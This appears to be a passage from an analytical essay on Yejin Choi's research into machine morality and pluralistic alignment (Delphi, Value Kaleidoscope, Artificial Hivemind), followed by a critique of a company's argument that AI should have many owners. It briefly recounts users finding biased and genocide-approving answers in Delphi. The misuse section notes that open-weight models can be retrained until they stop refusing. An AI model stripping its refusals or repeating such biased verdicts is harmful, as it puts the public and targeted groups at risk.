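Choi's best-known work on moral questions began with Delphi, a system that gave one answer to each question. Liwei Jiang, Choi and colleagues released it in October 2021 along with a paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* A user typed in an action, and Delphi returned a moral judgment. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong.

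The researchers trained Delphi on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements, compiled from five existing collections. Many of the situations came from online forums and an advice column, and American crowd workers supplied many of the judgements. The researchers started with UNICORN, the system that did so well on WinoGrande. People who checked Delphi's answers accepted up to 92.1% of them, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3 when it had no examples to follow. The researchers concluded that size alone had not given language models human values.

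The team also put Delphi online, where users quickly found terrible answers. It labelled a white man walking towards you at night as fine, but a black man doing the same as concerning. It also labelled genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy. The first answer repeats a common prejudice, while the second looks more like a shortcut in which a cheerful phrase outweighs the act it is attached to. The 92.1% average did not reveal either fault because it covered ordinary cases, whereas the public looked for strange ones, as CheckList's testers did.

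The team strengthened Delphi's guards against racism and sexism. According to the project website, Delphi's accuracy rose from 91.2% to 97.9% on statements about race and from 97.3% to 99.3% on statements about gender.

Zeerak Talat, Hagen Blix and colleagues thought no such patch could be enough. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), they argued that Delphi confused describing people's moral judgements with making its own. An action isn't wrong just because most crowd workers call it wrong. Training on such judgements also favours the majority view and discards people's reasons for disagreeing. And a program that prints "it's wrong" can't be asked to defend its judgement or be held responsible for it, as a person can.

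Delphi's creators replied that it was a research prototype that predicted people's judgements and was not meant to give advice. They also argued that AI systems already act in situations with moral consequences, so failing to teach them moral norms is not a neutral choice. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 describes Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants, with limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. The paper also tests a hybrid system based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea that moral reasoning should combine judgements about particular cases with general principles.

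The critics were right that Delphi's answers sounded authoritative despite its disclaimer, because the system was named after an oracle and printed verdicts such as "it's wrong." But the team's second argument has held up well. An insurer's claims model that drafts a letter to a widow needs to recognize what is cruel, even though its task doesn't call for a moral verdict.

### Three ways to be pluralistic

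Choi told Stanford HAI that models often reflect the assumption of a single "gold" answer, even though the right response can depend on cultural norms. She had encountered such norms as a girl in South Korea, where she was fascinated by a competition for flying wooden airplanes and one of the organisers questioned whether girls should take part.

*Value Kaleidoscope*, a 2023 paper by Taylor Sorensen, Choi and colleagues, replaced Delphi's verdict with a list of considerations. For 31,000 situations, GPT-4 generated 218,000 values, rights and duties that might bear on them, and human reviewers judged 91% of these to be good. The researchers then trained smaller models on this data. For lying to protect a friend's feelings, such a model can list both honesty and kindness and leave the user to weigh them. However, these models are distilled from GPT-4, so the considerations they learned are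 the ones GPT-4 generated.

A year later, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Choi and colleagues, including Ximing Lu, distinguished three ways a model could be pluralistic. The table applies each one to the question of whether the elderly father should move in.

| Kind | What the model does | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Covers the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply | "Some would say yes, out of duty to a parent. Others would protect his independence, or the couple's marriage." |
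| Steerable | Answers from a viewpoint that the user or developer has chosen | To a user who puts family duty first: "Yes, and start with the spare room." |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | "Yes" in 60% of attempts, "it depends" in 30% and "no" in 10%, if that is how the population divides |

The Overton kind takes its name from the Overton window, the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

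Someone has to decide which views count as reasonable for an Overton model and which population a distributional model should match, and both decisions are open to dispute. A steerable model may tell people only what they already believe. These kinds can also conflict. If 2% of people hold a reasonable view, an Overton model should always mention it, but a distributional model should give it only about 2% of the time.

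The paper also reported evidence that the usual training to make models helpful and safe can move their answers further from the spread of human opinion. A small calculation shows why this could happen. Take the 60/30/10 split above, and let *q* be the population's share for each answer and *p* the model's probability. Training on people's answers with the usual penalty minimises

−Σ *q* × log *p*

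which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the model learns to reproduce the split. Now suppose that reinforcement learning scores each answer by the share of people who approve of it. A model that keeps to the split earns 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 on average, while one that always says yes earns 0.60. The training therefore pushes it towards always saying yes. Developers usually limit how far a model can move, but the pressure remains.

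An insurer could use a distributional model to predict which disputed claims its handlers would disagree on, and send those to a senior person. The predicted disagreement is the most useful output for these claims, and a model trained on one approved answer per claim never learns to predict it. But if 60% of handlers would pay a disputed claim, the insurer shouldn't pay six in ten such homeowners at random.

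*Modular Pluralism* (2024), by Shangbin Feng, Choi and colleagues, is the closest link between this research and Noeri's many specialised AIs. It pairs one large model with small models, each trained on text from a different community. The large model can summarise the small models' outputs or pick the one that suits the user. In this system, varied models help to produce plural answers. However, one company could own every part of it, and Noeri has not said that it uses the method.

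### The hivemind

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang, Yuanjun Chai and colleagues, with Choi as senior author, suggests that models from different companies don't differ much, so a customer would get little variety by using several of them. The researchers collected about 26,000 requests that people had made to a chatbot and that had no single correct answer, such as requests for a poem, a slogan or project ideas. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and had each model answer each request 50 times, with settings that encourage variety.

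They compared the answers' embeddings. Within a single model, the average similarity between two answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, so switching models added little variety. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all the results fell into two groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success.

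The similarity scores may overstate how alike the answers are. Embeddings largely reflect a text's topic, as Jung and colleagues found with the Pokémon cards, and 50 answers to one request share a topic by design. Two different poems about autumn could score highly. The river and weaver metaphors are better evidence, because people have many other ways to think about time.

The paper also examined reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning in place of a human judge. Twenty-five people rated each of a set of answers, giving 31,250 ratings and comparisons. The reward models' scores followed the human ratings less closely when the raters disagreed or the answers were about equally good. A developer who trains a model on such scores may therefore be teaching it to favor one kind of answer where people's preferences vary. The experiment doesn't prove that reward models caused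 the sameness, which could also come from shared training text or from small models that learned from the same few teacher models.

Models giving the same answer is less of a problem in some jobs than in others. Two homeowners with identical burst pipes should get the same decision on their insurance claims. A laboratory looking for a new molecule would lose much more if its models all had the same idea, because it would be paying for five models and getting the ideas of one.

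### The argument for many owners

Choi and Guestrin make the case for many owners in an essay on Noeri's site, *The Plural of Intelligence*, and Guestrin made part of it in his September talk at Madrona's summit. Noeri and Wheatley quote or describe the main points. Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Life and culture have always grown in countless forms, and people's differences are the source of their collective intelligence.
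2. The people who know a problem best should build and own the AI that works on it.
3. If everyone relies instead on a single superintelligence, its blind spots become everyone's.
4. A company that builds on a central AI is like one that relies on a consultant who also advises its competitors, can change the terms at will and can never join the staff.
5. One or two companies that own the models cannot be allowed to control the future of intelligence. (This is Guestrin's point from the summit.)

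Conclusion: AI should take many forms, and those who use it should own it.

The first and third steps are about varied models, and the last two are about power. The second step is meant to connect them, and it is the weakest. At an insurer, the claims handlers know the problem best and their corrections would train the model, but the insurer would own it. Spreading ownership from two AI companies to 10,000 insurers, banks and hospitals is a real change, but it gives claims handlers nothing and doesn't give homeowners much.

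Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues made a related argument five years earlier in *How AI Fails Us* (2021). They objected to the dominant vision of AI because it concentrates power and decisions in an engineering elite, and because it aims for autonomous systems that outperform people. They wanted AI that helps people create and cooperate. An insurer that owned its claims model and used it to lay off its claims handlers would meet the standard in Noeri's essay but not theirs.

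The essay also presents a choice between many AIs and a single one, but hardly anyone in the industry publicly defends a single one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an interview in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argues against a single superintelligence. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, suggest that general AI may arrive as societies of agents that together can do more than any one model. But OpenAI and Google could supply all those AIs themselves, so agreeing that there will be many AIs doesn't settle who will own them.

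### Different owners, same blind spots

The third step assumes that AIs with different owners will make different mistakes. Suppose three claims models are each wrong on 10% of claims, and the insurer goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong together on only 2.8% of claims:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Suppose instead that all three started from the same base model and that half of each one's errors come from it, so that they are all wrong together on 5% of claims. Even if the remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 5.8% of claims, twice as many as before. Adding a hundred more models from the same base would not bring the figure below 5%.

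Real models seem closer to this case than to the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models also shared many errors across companies.

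That is awkward for Noeri, whose published tests mostly started from one base model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If a thousand customers did the same, their models would all inherit the same weaknesses. The consequences could be serious for people who deal with several of those customers. A May 2026 Stanford HAI article on hiring algorithms warns of "systemic rejection", in which the same applicant fails everywhere. A homeowner whose way of writing confuses the shared base model could likewise fail with every insurer that builds on it.

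The best reply is that fine-tuning changes a model most on the job it was trained for, which is where its owner most needs it to be right. Each insurer's model would learn different things about floods and fraud from that insurer's files. This is plausible, and *Artificial Hivemind* doesn't contradict it, because it tested general models. But Noeri would have to show it, perhaps by running several customers' models, with their permission, on the same test cases and counting how often they fail on the same ones. Noeri could also deliberately give customers different base models, even where one base scores slightly higher. Each customer has little reason to accept a lower score for the sake of variety across all customers, so this may not happen unless someone pays for it.

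### The advantages of size

A central provider can spread the cost of a model over all its customers and keep its chips busy. If a rented chip costs $3 an hour and can process 10,000 claims in that time, a provider that uses its full capacity pays 0.03 cents per claim. An insurer that rents the same chip for 500 claims an hour pays 0.6 cents per claim, 20 times as much. That gap is too small to matter next to the cost of an hour of a handler's time, but it would matter with a large model that needs dozens of chips.

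A single provider could also pool experience from many customers. If a new kind of fraud appears three times at each of 100 insurers, each insurer's own model has three examples to learn from. A provider that served all of them could learn from 300, if their contracts allowed it. Noeri promises its customers ownership of their data, which keeps the examples separate.

Investors appear to favor large companies. The 45 companies on Madrona's 2026 list of notable private AI companies have raised $410 billion. Bishop (2026), in *Madrona's annual IA40 list shows an AI industry splitting in two*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the data company Databricks account for 92% of that total, which leaves about $33 billion for the other 42.

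The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the money has not produced a lasting lead. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, he points out that the top-ranked model changed four times in four weeks in late 2025, and that prices kept falling. He put the best open-weight models perhaps three months behind the best closed ones as of March 2026. On this view, an insurer can let the big AI companies compete, use an open model that is good enough, and add its own knowledge cheaply.

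However, someone has to keep paying for the open models, and Naam notes that Chinese companies make most of them. If those companies stopped publishing their models, Noeri's customers would keep the ones they had, but those would slowly fall behind. Owning a specialist model protects a company much better against a supplier changing its terms than against a shortage of new base models.

For many customers, that protection will still be worth some extra cost. An insurer that can run its own claims model is in a stronger position when its supplier raises prices, even if it never switches. The consultant comparison is persuasive on this point, and economies of scale don't refute it. Buyers differ on the matter, however. Bishop (2026), in *The biggest unresolved question in AI right now*, describes a split at the Madrona summit where Guestrin spoke over relying on a single AI provider.

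### Misuse

Wide ownership also gives more people the ability to do harm. A central provider can refuse a request, look for signs of abuse and close an account. But someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it until it stops refusing, and nobody can take the copy back.

A model that sorts water-damage claims for an insurer is no threat to the general public. The danger comes from the general model it is built on, which has to be both capable and public for the insurer to own its specialist model outright. Noeri didn't publish those base models, but its promise of ownership works best when others do.

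In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), Naam defends a messy world of many AIs over one with a single, supposedly perfect AI, though he accepts that the messy world will bring accidents and malicious use. He argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He concludes that anyone who wants to restrict access should have to produce extremely strong evidence. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he adds that defenders of critical infrastructure need broad access to AI too, but acknowledges that many AI safety thinkers would prefer fewer models under tight control.

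Rod Deyo, a reader, replied to the July essay that diversity isn't automatically good, and asked people to imagine a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The comparison is unfair to most AI, which has many peaceful uses, but it points to the gap in the argument from history. Many owners make the world safer only if the defenders among them can keep up with the attackers. Defenders may be able to do this in computer security, where they can repair a flaw permanently, but it is harder to believe they could with an engineered disease.

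Naam's history is a strong argument against a monopoly but a much weaker one for publishing every model. Thousands of companies could own narrow systems, and a dozen competing suppliers could provide the base models, while the few models with the most dangerous skills stayed under restricted access. For those few, he also seems to put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a company that waits can still publish next year but can't take a model back once it's published. The strongest objection is that concentrated control may be just as hard to undo. That is a reason to give any restriction an end date and an outside reviewer, but it doesn't require giving everyone the model now.

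Choi has not sounded as if she expects AI to run out of control. Marchese (2022), in *An A.I. Pioneer on What We Should Really Fear*, introduced her as thinking that the gravest concerns should probably be tempered. That was in December, before GPT-4, and she may see it differently now.

### Who gains from the argument

Noeri sells help with building and owning AI, so it earns more if companies decide they should own theirs. Its investors have similar interests. Two years before Noeri's launch, Madrona's *Highlights From the 2024 IA Summit* (2024) said that no single model would dominate. Nvidia can sell chips to every company that trains its own models. Wheatley notes that Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a fine-tuning service, makes similar arguments about a future with many models.

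None of this makes the argument wrong, and the companies that sell central models have at least as much money at stake in the opposite conclusion. But it does mean customers should apply the essay's test to its authors. Noeri will advise competing insurers, it can change its terms when a contract ends, and an insurer can't bring it in-house. Customers would keep their models but, like Turi's customers, they could still lose the supplier of the tools.
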